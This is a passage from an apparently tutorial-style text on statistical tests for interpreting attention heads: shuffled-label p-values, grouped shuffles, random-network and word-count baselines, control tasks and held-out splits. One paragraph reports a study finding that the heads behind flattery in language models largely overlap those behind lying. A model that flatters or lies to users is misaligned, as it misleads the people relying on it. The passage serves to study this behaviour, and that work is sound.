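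That probability is still low, but the shuffles did not repeat every choice made in the analysis. The analysis excludes a fifth important head, which ranked only 114th, as outside the scope of the prediction. Including it gives a probability of 0.006 with the original score and cut-off, before adjusting for the alternatives.

Any steps fitted using the labels also need to be repeated in every shuffle. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trained a simple classifier on language models' internal vectors to recognise how a piece of evidence bears on a question. In one test, it used the labels to choose the classifier's settings, so it chose them again after every shuffle. Keeping the same settings would have given the real labels an advantage, because the settings would have been tuned to them.

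*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows that a shuffle test can mislead when it holds an estimated value fixed. Braun looked for signs that language models had seen test questions during training, and subtracted an estimated baseline to allow for ordinary differences between the sets of questions. The shuffles held this baseline fixed, although the estimate varied more than the shuffled results. When Braun included that variation, the p-value of the only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

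A script can repeat the choice of a head or a cut-off thousands of times, but it cannot easily repeat how Liu and colleagues read lists of top words and thought of names for them. The maximum-score correction therefore does not account for the freedom to invent a label, although it does account for searching for the head that best matches a fixed one.

### Which labels can trade places

All of these p-values depend on exchangeability. Winkler and colleagues define observations as exchangeable if rearranging them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. For the shuffled-label test, this means every assignment of labels the shuffle can produce would be equally likely if the weights and domains were unrelated. The assumption fails if the documents come in groups that differ in both weights and labels.

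Suppose that two publishers supplied the eight documents:

| Publisher | Weights of medical documents | Weights of legal documents |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.31, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Second | 0.19 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 |

The first publisher's documents, which are mostly medical, have the four highest weights, perhaps because the head responds to a phrase in their page header. An ordinary shuffle would move medical labels freely between publishers, breaking the link between those labels and high weights even though that link has nothing to do with the documents' subject.

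The remedy is to shuffle the labels within each publisher. The first publisher's single legal label can go to any of its four documents, and the second publisher's single medical label can go to any of its own four. That gives 4 × 4 = 16 assignments. The real one has the highest AUC, so the p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625. This is the smallest possible p-value, so no set of weights for these documents could have reached the usual 5% threshold.

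The restricted shuffle also raises the baseline AUC, which averages 0.75 across the 16 assignments instead of the 0.5 expected from an unrestricted shuffle. The difference between publishers therefore accounts for more than half of the gap between 0.5 and 0.94.

A better balance of documents would lower the smallest possible p-value without requiring a larger collection. If each publisher had supplied two medical and two legal documents, 36 assignments would remain and the smallest p-value would be 0.028. If one publisher had supplied all the medical documents and the other all the legal ones, only the real assignment would remain. The p-value would then always be 1, and no shuffle could separate subject from publisher. Shi and colleagues came close to this situation by taking their business articles largely from *The Boston Globe*.

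Groups can also be based on a continuous property, such as length. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained only on images place pictures of related words near each other. Related words might also look alike, so they compared their results with those from category labels shuffled only among words of similar length within clusters of similarly spelled words. A study of attention could similarly shuffle domain labels among articles of about the same length. The groups should be narrow, since a group that contains both 200-word and 2,000-word articles does little to control for length.

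Attention heads can be shuffled too. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 heads most important for flattery in one language model were also among the 15 most important for lying. Some overlap would be likely if important heads were concentrated in certain layers for any task, which they might be, so the researchers shuffled heads only within their own layer. In all eight models they tested this way, the overlap was still greater than chance (p < 0.0001).

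### Shuffling whole units

Passages from the same book must keep a shared label when the labels are shuffled. A collection of 500 passages from eight books, four medical and four legal, has only eight independent labels, because all passages from a book share its subject and style. Shuffling labels passage by passage would create millions of assignments that no real collection of books could produce. The shuffled scores would then vary too little, and an unremarkable match would look significant.

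An example from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, shows the size of this effect. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) uses recordings from 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy people. The recordings yield 13,170 four-second segments, each labeled with the diagnosis of the person it came from. Zare shuffled the diagnoses among people, gave each person's new diagnosis to all of their segments, and refitted the classifier that predicts the diagnosis.

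BIOT, one of five EEG models in the study, had an AUC of 0.836 with the real diagnoses. With shuffled diagnoses, its AUC averaged 0.503, with a standard deviation of 0.073. None of the 100 shuffles did as well as the real diagnoses, so the p-value was 1/101, or 0.0099. A simple formula gives the same standard deviation for 65 independent cases, but about 0.005 for 13,170 independent segments. Shuffling segments individually could therefore have made even an AUC of 0.52 look highly significant.

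The right unit for shuffling depends on where the labels vary. In another of Zare's datasets, each of 23 epilepsy patients contributed segments both with and without a seizure. Zare shuffled the labels within each patient, so differences between patients didn't affect the comparison. The REVE model had an AUC of 0.793, compared with an average of 0.502 for shuffled labels.

The test can also show that a score that might have seemed convincing is weak evidence. When Zare used REVE to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia, with one averaged recording per person, the AUC was 0.670. Nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high, which gives a p-value of 10/101, or 0.099.

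Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled their texts individually, although the language model had written 100 answers to each of 40 prompts. Keeping the answers to each prompt together during shuffling would have been safer and would probably have raised the shuffled average of 1.43. The real difference was so much larger that their conclusion would probably still have held.

Labels on words raise a similar problem. Medical terms such as "acute myocardial infarction" span several tokens, and neighbouring tokens often have similar attention weights. Scattering the medical labels over single tokens would break up these runs and again make the shuffled scores too uniform. Moving whole terms, or shifting the entire sequence of labels along the text, is better. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes the same difficulty with brain scans taken in quick succession, where researchers can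 shuffle people but not the scans of one person.

### Shuffling training labels or attention weights

Researchers use the word "shuffling" for several experiments that test different things.

| What the researcher shuffles | What happens to the classifier | What the result bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Domain labels | It stays the same | Whether weights and domains agree more than chance would allow |
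| Training labels | It goes through training again | Whether the match depends on having learned the task |
| Attention weights inside the classifier | It makes new predictions with the altered weights | Whether its predictions depend on where the weight falls |

Shuffling the domain labels after training is easy to confuse with retraining on shuffled labels if the domain labels were also the training labels, as they were for Yang and colleagues. After training, the classifier's weights already reflect the real labels, so they will usually match the real labels better than shuffled ones, at least on the training documents. Only retraining on shuffled labels would show what the weights look like when the classifier hasn't learned the real ones.

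Some tests that shuffle attention weights belong with the first row of the table. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests whether a later token in a prompt attends to an opening prefix about a concept more than expected by chance. The test shuffles the recorded weights over token positions, excluding the first token, which is an attention sink, and the later token's attention to itself. For a match score, shuffling weights among words is equivalent to shuffling labels, because both pair weights and labels at random. The model never uses the shuffled weights, so the test shows where attention falls but not whether the output would change if it fell elsewhere.

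### What a small p-value leaves open

The shuffled-label test can show that a result is unlikely to be due to chance, but a confound would produce a small p-value just as reliably as a real response to the domain. In Zare's study, a simple classifier could tell which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUC of 1.000 for all five EEG models. With shuffled labels, the average AUC was between 0.488 and 0.506. The datasets clearly differ, but nobody can say which differences the classifier used, because the equipment, processing, patients and mix of diagnoses all varied between them. Shuffling within groups controls only for confounds that a researcher has thought of and recorded.

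Domain labels make this problem hard to avoid. Braun requires that someone who sees only the texts be unable to guess better than chance which set a text belongs to. Sets from different websites or periods fail this requirement. Medical and legal documents are bound to fail it, since anyone can tell them apart. A test of whether attention and domain are connected is still valid, but a connection is much less surprising. Medical documents share words such as "patient", "dose" and "hospital", so a head that responds only to "patient" can easily show a stronger connection to the real labels than to shuffled ones without responding to medicine as a subject.

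The p-value is also a poor measure of how strong a match is. With 2,500 documents of each kind, an AUC of 0.52 would have a p-value of about 0.007, although the head would barely distinguish the two domains. In the publisher example, the p-value could not fall below 0.0625, even with an AUC of 0.94. Researchers should therefore report the match score and the average of the shuffled scores alongside the p-value.

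Finally, the test doesn't use the classifier's output, so even a head with a p-value of 0.0001 may have almost no influence on that output, like the medical head in the spam filter.

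## Untrained models and word counts as comparisons

Attention can match the domain labels more closely than it matches any shuffled set, even if training contributed nothing to the match. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the text, so even a simple count of the word "patient" would pass this test.

An untrained head with random weights can pass too. Its score for each word is random, so it may happen to favour "patient" over "plaintiff". Suppose this gives it slightly higher attention weights in medical documents, with an AUC of 0.55. With 2,500 documents of each kind, that is about six standard deviations above the 0.5 expected from shuffled labels.

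To find out what training contributed, researchers have to leave the texts and labels alone and replace the trained attention with something else.

### A ladder of comparisons

| Comparison | What replaces the trained attention | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention | The same weight on every token | Does the head favour domain words at all? |
| Word counts | Weights based on how common each word is | Does the match go beyond a preference for rare words? |
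| Random weights | The same network with random parameters | Does the match need any training? |
| Pretrained model | The network before fine-tuning, its further training on the classification task | Did the classification task add to the match? |
| Shuffled training labels | The same network, trained again on wrong labels | Does the match depend on the real link between texts and training labels? |
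| Other heads | Heads from the same layer | Is the match particular to this head? |

The right comparison depends on the claim. Someone who claims that a classifier learned to attend to medicine from its training labels needs to compare it with the pretrained model, or with a model trained on shuffled labels if there was no pretraining. The comparisons also don't form a strict order of difficulty, since a head can do better than random weights but worse than word counts.

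Uniform attention can be a surprisingly strong baseline. It replaces the weighted average of word vectors with a plain average, which did almost as well as ordinary attention on the restaurant sentences used by Tulkens and van Cranenburgh.

For word counts, a common choice is tf-idf, which multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a measure of its rarity in the collection. As weights on the tokens of one text, this becomes

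$$\alpha_t = \frac{\log(N/n_t)}{\sum_k \log(N/n_k)}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ is the number that contain the word at position $t$. A word that occurs three times collects its weight three times, which takes care of its frequency in the text.

Without the special marker, the earlier text has 99 tokens, 12 of them medical. If the medical words each occur in 1% of documents, 37 other words each occur in 10%, and the remaining 50 tokens are words like "the" that occur in every document, then the medical tokens get 39% of the tf-idf weight, a ratio of about 3.2. The attention head's ratio was 4.1, so it gave medical words about four times the weight that uniform attention would, but only about a quarter more than tf-idf, which uses no model.

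For classifiers built on BERT, the pretrained model is an important comparison. If its attention matches the human-assigned domain labels just as well before fine-tuning, the classification labels did not produce the match, although the classifier may still use what BERT learned in pretraining. Retraining on shuffled labels takes the most computation of these comparisons, and it also applies to networks without pretraining.

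Researchers have to give the untrained models and word counts every advantage they gave the trained model. A researcher who picks the best of 144 trained heads should also pick the best of 144 heads in each randomly initialized model, and can then calculate a p-value as in the shuffled-label test. Similarly, someone could name a mix of trained and untrained heads from their top words, without knowing which heads were trained.

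### Saliency maps and control tasks

Several of these comparisons come from work on images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods meant to highlight the pixels an image classifier relies on. In one test, they replaced the classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the highlighting changed. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its highlighting with that of a network trained on the correct labels.

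Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. The maps from plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel affects the output, did change. For two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, but the correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once when it took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the label.

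Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without any training. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, and they warn that a person could easily mistake the edges for an explanation. Word counts are the closest equivalent for text.

To be useful for attention, the test has to compare scores for how well the weights match the domain labels, instead of comparing heat maps. Attention weights are calculated from the network's parameters, so random parameters will nearly always produce different weights. But two sets of weights can differ on every word and still match the labels equally well.

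Control tasks come from research on probes, small models trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from another model's internal vectors. A probe can succeed because the vectors contain the property, or because it has memorised each word's label. To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random part of speech and kept it fixed, so "cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

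A linear probe on vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did almost equally well on the real task, but the larger probe could have done so mostly by memorising.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the probe reads a random model, so the control measures the vectors as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving every word one fixed label may produce a trivial task unlike natural language. That objection matters less for domain labels, since a word like "stent" is medical nearly everywhere.

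The idea also works well for match scores, even though they need no probe. A researcher could replace each word in the medical list with a random word that is about equally common in the collection, then calculate the attention ratio again. A head that just gives more attention to rare words would score as well on the random list as on the medical one. Shuffling the labels across tokens would not reveal this, because it would put many of the labels on words like "the".

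### What random networks can do

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which predicted sentiment from the vectors of a random BERT, also tested whether a trained BERT does better. It used 1,000 sentences from IMDb film reviews. For each layer of the trained BERT, it averaged the vectors of each sentence and trained a linear probe to predict from the average whether the sentence was positive or negative. It repeated this with 100 copies of BERT that had new random parameters, and scored every probe by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set.

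Every layer of the trained BERT model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the untrained models. The trained model may still have been better, since its advantage over the untrained models grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have confirmed it. But someone who compared BERT only with guessing would have attributed the whole result to training, when untrained networks could do nearly as well.

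The likely reason is that a random network still gives each word its own vector. The average of those vectors contains information about which words occurred, and a probe can learn which patterns in it go with praise. Telling medical texts from legal ones should be easier still, since their vocabularies differ more than those of good and bad reviews.

For parts of speech, the experiment used 500 sentences of news text and again 100 random models. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random models, and by a much smaller margin than over a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

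In a third experiment, probes on the language model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random models kept the trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced that to about 38% by the end of the network, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. By the final layers this small advantage was about 25 standard deviations, because the random models hardly differed from one another. An attention study could also randomise only the layers above the word vectors, to separate what a head has learned from what the word vectors supply.

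All three experiments concern probes, which are fitted to the labels. An attention ratio for a head chosen in advance is not fitted to them, so a random head will usually be less likely to score well. Searching for the best head or the best name reintroduces some fitting.

Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, tested labels closer to domain labels. They had a language model write two million short stories, each with a set topic (such as pirates or gardens), theme, style and narrative device. They trained small language models on the stories without these labels, then trained probes to recover the labels from the models. When the models' weights were random, the probes reached only about 40% of their best accuracy, though this was well above chance. When the models were trained but their attention was disabled, the probes reached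 50% to 80% of their best accuracy. Training therefore helped, but a good part of what the models learned about the stories did not depend on attention.

Scores for how interpretable a network looks can fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from the internal vectors of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They sampled 100 features at each layer they studied, and a language model described each feature from example texts. The language model then used only the description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in other examples. If it judges accurately, the features seem to stand for something.

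The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but differed more in small models. Heap and colleagues also fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A consistent vector for each word seems to be enough to produce features that a language model can describe.

Features in the random models each tended to respond to one token or a few, while features in the trained model's later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract. Heap and colleagues say that trained models may well contain meaningful features, but that the average score does not reflect this. For example, a "hospital" head that responds only to the token "hospital" could be just as easy to describe as one that responds to medicine.

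Other methods do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for readable features in individual dimensions of three language models and their random counterparts. The trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. None of the random models produced a coherent feature. The paper attributes their above-chance scores to similarities between word vectors that pass through the random layers. It tested only one random version of each model, so it is unclear how much their scores would vary from one random version to another.

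### Topics from co-occurrence alone

If a trained classifier's attention matches the domain labels better than a random model's does, training mattered, but it may not have been training on classification. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) shows how attention can come to follow topics when a network has only learned to fill in missing words, as BERT does in pretraining.

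Their explanation starts with an artificial language in which every word belongs to exactly one topic and each document mixes a few topics. To predict a missing word, a network has to infer which topics the document covers, and only words from the same topic help with that. In a simplified one-layer transformer, attention stays close to uniform early in training while the value matrix, which determines what each word contributes, learns which words belong together, and then the attention weights begin to change.

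Li and colleagues then work out which weights are best at this later stage. Let $\alpha$ be the attention between different words of the same topic, divided by the attention between words of different topics. Let $\beta$ be the same ratio for two occurrences of one word. With $v$ words in each topic, $\tau$ topics in a document and $T$ topics overall, the best weights satisfy

$$\lambda_1(\tau-1) \;<\; \frac{v-1}{v}\,\alpha + \frac{1}{v}\,\beta \;<\; \lambda_2 T$$

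The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on how training hides words. With the masking rates used in the experiments, $\lambda_1$ is about 0.58. The result holds in the limit of many topics per document. In that limit the lower bound is well above 1, so words attend more to their own topic than to others. The result fixes only the weighted average of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so a network that attends mainly to repeats of the same word can do exactly as well as one that attends to the whole topic.

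They also tested real models on Wikipedia text, after using a standard topic model to sort words into 100 topics. Each figure is the average attention between words of the same topic, divided by the average between words of different topics. The range comes from varying the number of words included in each topic.

| Model | Attention within topics / between topics |
|---|---|
| BERT | 1.22–1.32 |
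| RoBERTa | 1.22–1.40 |
| ELECTRA | 1.95–2.14 |
| BERT with random weights | 1.00 |

None of these models had been trained on domain labels. Even before fine-tuning, BERT had about 30% more attention within topics than between them. If a researcher fine-tuned it to sort articles into medicine and law and then measured a 30% difference, the result would be well above the random model's but about the same as before fine-tuning.

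The topics in this test came from word co-occurrence, which the models also learned from, so some agreement is unsurprising. Human-assigned labels would be a harder test, though words such as "dose" and "hospital" also occur together. Even in the artificial language, learned attention was not essential. When Li and colleagues kept attention uniform and trained only the value matrix, the network filled in missing words almost as well.

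### Random heads from the same model

A researcher who has picked out a "medical" head can compare it with other heads in the same trained network. This needs no further training, but a study of models that answer questions about images shows that the result depends on which heads count as a fair comparison.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the attention heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by how much attention they gave to the relevant part of an image. They varied the ranking method in 12 ways and kept the top 100 heads each time. They then directed the attention of each set of heads to a chosen part of an image and measured whether the model's answer matched that part.

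None of the 12 sets steered the answer significantly better than random heads from the same layers. When Kadir and Sonntag instead chose random heads that resembled the chosen ones in how much attention they gave to images overall, four of the 12 sets beat all 20 of the random sets they were compared with. Luck may explain part of the change, because each set had only 20 comparisons and the scores varied widely. In a different test, which prevented the heads from attending to the image at all, the results held with either choice of random heads. Two of the sets also beat all 250 random sets from the same layers, by 17 to 19 standard deviations.

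Comparing against a single random set would have been worse than using the wrong kind of random set. The 12 chosen sets had steering scores between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. Any of the chosen sets could therefore have looked excellent or useless, depending on which random set was drawn. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one random set.

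These experiments intervene on the model, whereas a match score is calculated only from its weights. Both need many suitable comparisons. For text, the comparison heads should come from the same layer and put a similar share of attention on ordinary words, because a head that puts 0.98 of its attention on a special marker is a poor comparison for one that attends to the text.

A head can also stand out from other heads without being specialised. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) picked the five most important of 144 heads for a copying task by switching heads off. On new data, removing these five did more damage than removing almost any of 1,000 random sets, and the same was true for random sets from the same layers. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078, rising to 0.274 when the experiment was repeated).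 A head that stands out for medicine should likewise be tested against the labels for law, sport and business, because it may simply respond to nouns.

### Is a random model a fair comparison?

A random model is too easy to beat if it is the only comparison. Nobody believes that a random network understands medicine, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison a low bar. A newly initialised transformer often has small parameters, which make the scores for all tokens nearly equal and the attention nearly uniform. The random model then adds little to the first row of the ladder.

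A random model is a better comparison when it keeps more of the trained model's properties. Heap and colleagues drew random parameters with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix, and the resulting networks resembled the trained ones more closely than networks at the start of training did. Keeping the trained word vectors as well makes the test stricter. However, only a comparison with the pretrained model can show whether training on the classification task mattered.

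Others object that random networks are too strong. They preserve the identity of every word, so a trained model may fail to beat them even though it has learned a great deal. Hewitt and Liang give a good example. They used a linear probe to predict parts of speech from two trained layers of ELMo and from an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's basic word vectors:

| Vectors | Accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
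|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |

Training added almost nothing to the probe's accuracy on the second layer. But selectivity was much higher after training, because the probe was worse at identifying individual words from that layer. It had to rely more on other information, which suggests that the layer had learned about parts of speech.

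A tie with a random model therefore casts doubt on the evidence for learning, but it does not show that no learning took place. Separating learning from vocabulary requires cases where the two predict different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using a property that cannot be read from the words themselves. For domains, ambiguous words such as "cell" and "suit" would work. "Cell" belongs to medicine in a report on a tumour and to law in a report on a prison. Word counts give it the same rarity in both reports, and a random network has not learned to favour it in the medical one. If a trained head gives "cell" much more weight in the medical report, and does the same for many such words, vocabulary alone is no longer a good explanation.

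## Held-out comparisons

In a held-out comparison, the researcher chooses an interpretation of the attention weights using one set of data, then scores it on data that played no part in the choice. This removes the doubt that arises when someone finds a head by searching for one that passes a test. For example, a trained head passes a hard test if it gives "cell" more weight in reports on tumours than in reports on prisons, but not if someone searched for a head that does this.

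### Discovery and confirmation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the documents into a discovery part and a confirmation part before calculating any match scores.
2. Explore the discovery part freely. Compare heads, read their top words, and try out names, scores and cut-offs.
3. Write down a single reading, including the head, its name, the tokens to leave out, the match score and the result that would count as failure.
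4. Calculate that score once on the confirmation part, with a p-value from shuffled labels.

Step 2 may involve thousands of readings, yet the test in step 4 keeps its error rate. Let $D_1$ be the discovery data and $p_2$ the p-value from the confirmation data. If the weights have no real connection with the labels, then

$$P(p_2 \le 0.05 \mid D_1) \le 0.05$$

for every possible $D_1$. The exploration decides which reading goes forward, but by the time the new labels come in, that reading is one fixed rule, and a fixed rule gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. Suppose that each part has 25 medical and 25 legal documents and that none of 12 heads responds to either subject. The best head in the discovery part will have an AUC of about 0.63 on average. In the confirmation part, the same head will average 0.50.

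The guarantee covers only one test. Someone who fails and then tests another idea on the confirmation part has turned it into discovery data, and three independent attempts raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 14%. The discovery and confirmation parts must also be independent, and duplicate texts can break that independence. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular fake news collection of about 45,000 articles and found that, in an ordinary random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

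Splitting also reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose one of the 12 heads has a true AUC of 0.65 and there are 50 medical and 50 legal documents. A researcher who knew in advance which head to test would detect the effect about 84% of the time with all 100 documents, but only 57% of the time with half of them. A researcher who splits the documents must first identify the right head in the discovery half, which happens about 59% of the time if the other 11 heads are independent noise. The procedure therefore succeeds about a third of the time. The maximum-score correction, which uses all 100 documents, would succeed nearly half the time.

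A split is therefore the weaker method when a script can repeat every choice, but it also covers the naming of heads. The loss of power hardly matters in a collection of thousands of documents. With the eight documents of the earlier example, a split would leave only two medical and two legal documents for the test. Their labels can be assigned in only six ways, so the p-value could never fall below 1/6, or about 0.17, and the result could not be significant.

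### A split applied to attention heads

Huang used such a split in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* for a copying experiment that involved neither domain labels nor attention weights. Each example gave four random words and a full stop, then repeated the first three words, and the language model GPT-2 small had to supply the fourth. Huang divided 200 examples into equal halves before measuring anything, then measured how much switching off each head lowered the log-probability of the correct word.

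The 144 heads ranked almost identically in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974). Switching off one of the five heads ranked highest in the discovery half lowered the right word's log-probability in the other half by 0.412 on average, cutting its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers as the top five.

Huang tested whether these heads were specific to copying by subtracting each head's effect on addition problems from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones. This was the borderline result that later weakened. The same comparison was convincing on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model (p = 0.001).

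The correlation of 0.974 mainly shows that 100 examples were enough to rank the heads on this task, because both halves used the same template and the same pool of words. A split of this kind also can't reveal a mistake that affects both halves. Huang began with an existing program that switched off the wrong numbers, because it acted after the layer had mixed its heads together. None of its top five heads were in the correct top five, but there is no reason to expect that its ranking would have changed between the halves.

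### What to hold out

Documents are the easiest thing to hold out, and often the least informative.

| Held out | What a repeated match makes less likely | What could still produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Luck in the first sample | Anything the two parts share, such as a publisher |
| Publishers | House style or a page header | Length or word rarity, if they go with the subject everywhere |
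| Whole corpora | The habits of one collection | A few words common to all medical writing |
| Domains | Dependence on one contrast, such as medicine against law | A broader property, such as technical vocabulary |
| Training runs | An accident of one set of starting values | A preference that the training data give every run |
| Labelling scheme | The quirks of one set of definitions | A confound that goes with both schemes |

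### Publishers

Suppose that two publishers supply 200 documents. The first supplies 80 medical and 20 legal documents, all with a page header that head 7 attends to. The second supplies 20 medical and 80 legal documents without the header. Head 7 has a weight of 0.30 in every document from the first publisher and 0.10 in every document from the second, whatever the subject. A random medical document then has a higher weight than a random legal one 64% of the time and ties with it 32% of the time, so the AUC, which counts ties as half, is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

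A random split gives each half about 40 medical and 10 legal documents from the first publisher, and about 10 medical and 40 legal documents from the second, so the AUC is about 0.80 in both halves. The confirmation test yields a very small p-value, and the researcher reports that the medical head has replicated. Documents from a third publisher, without the header, would all have a weight of 0.10, giving an AUC of 0.5. Shuffling within publishers would also reveal that publisher is confounded with domain.

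Research on news classifiers suggests that this is a serious problem in practice, although it measured accuracy rather than attention. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to recognise unreliable news in a collection where every article takes the label of its website. Accuracy was 96.9% with a random split but fell to 80.4% when the test articles came from new websites, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then reassigned the labels among websites at random, so the model could only learn which site had which label. Accuracy with a random split was still 95.0%.

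Accuracy on new websites was averaged over five splits, with individual splits ranging from below 60% to above 90%. Accuracy was higher on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. A single held-out publisher may therefore be unusually easy or hard, so it is better to hold out several and repeat the test with different ones.

The held-out articles may also be more difficult. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (2020), on the political leaning of news, controls for this by using the same 1,200 test articles from 12 outlets in both versions of its experiment. The versions differ only in whether the training data include the other 5,470 articles from those outlets. In *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023), a BERT classifier for left, centre and right scored 0.749 with a random split and 0.516 on unknown outlets.

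The right unit to hold out depends on the collection. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends keeping all items from the same natural unit, such as a court, a magazine or a company, in the same split. It treats balancing the data as a separate task. In a collection of web homepages, balancing the topics removed one confound but did not stop information from passing between the training and test sets through shared snapshots.

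### Whole corpora

Texts from many publishers may still share habits specific to one kind of writing. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that an interpretation can be very convincing on one collection of texts and wrong on another. They studied neurons, meaning the 768 numbers in the final vector of BERT's classification token, rather than attention weights.

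They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT without fine-tuning it. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each neuron they chose, they read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret from its top Quora questions, but its top sentences had different themes in the other datasets. The Quora questions included several about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences included some that opened with a date and described an event, such as a wartime air battle or a football club's plans for a stadium. In the novels, they included descriptions of characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

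Two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences shared a pattern, without knowing whether the set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the 29 random sets. They also found one in 82% of the 33 sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, so the patterns were not specific to individual neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

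Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so a neuron's highest activations come from a different region in each collection. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the top ten sentences tend to have something in common whatever the neuron responds to. Third, annotators vary in how readily they see patterns; one reported an average of 1.6 per set and another 0.56.

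Testing on a held-out half of the Quora questions would probably have confirmed the song interpretation, because the same kinds of question would have ranked highest again. Only a different collection could show that the interpretation was wrong. Someone who names an attention head after its top documents could easily make the same mistake.

Some patterns held across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection into five groups by a neuron's value and counted 915 common words in each group. Within one collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four collections for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than expected by chance in all four. They call a direction that keeps its meaning everywhere a global concept, and one that keeps its meaning only within a single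 collection a dataset-level concept.

### Other domains and other labels

Testing whether a head is medical requires medical documents, but a researcher can hold out the domain they are compared with. For example, a medical head found by comparing medical and legal documents should also have higher weights in medical articles than in sports reports. A researcher can also hold out subfields of medicine. A head chosen on cardiology documents should respond to paediatrics too, unless it is specific to cardiology. If the claim is broader, such as that the head responds to specialist vocabulary, a fair test would use a whole new field, such as engineering.

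A second labelling scheme tests whether the match depends on where one group of people drew the boundaries between domains. One archive may file reports of malpractice trials under law and another under medicine. The documents that the two schemes label differently matter most, since schemes that agree on nearly everything will produce nearly the same score. If the match holds only under the first scheme, the head may respond to a quirk of how the first archive files documents, such as whether a hospital appears in the headline.

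### Training runs

All of these tests can use a single trained classifier. Retraining it with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the examples, shows whether the match was an accident of one run.

For a classifier with one set of attention weights per text, researchers can compare runs directly. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained each of their classifiers with ten seeds, on tasks that included sorting news and detecting diabetes from medical records. Accuracy usually varied by only one or two percentage points, but 40–60% of the top 20% of words by attention differed between seeds. If this figure is the Jaccard distance they define (1 minus IoU), two runs still shared between 57% and 75% of their top words. *SEAT* (2022) also reports that ordinary attention is unstable across seeds.

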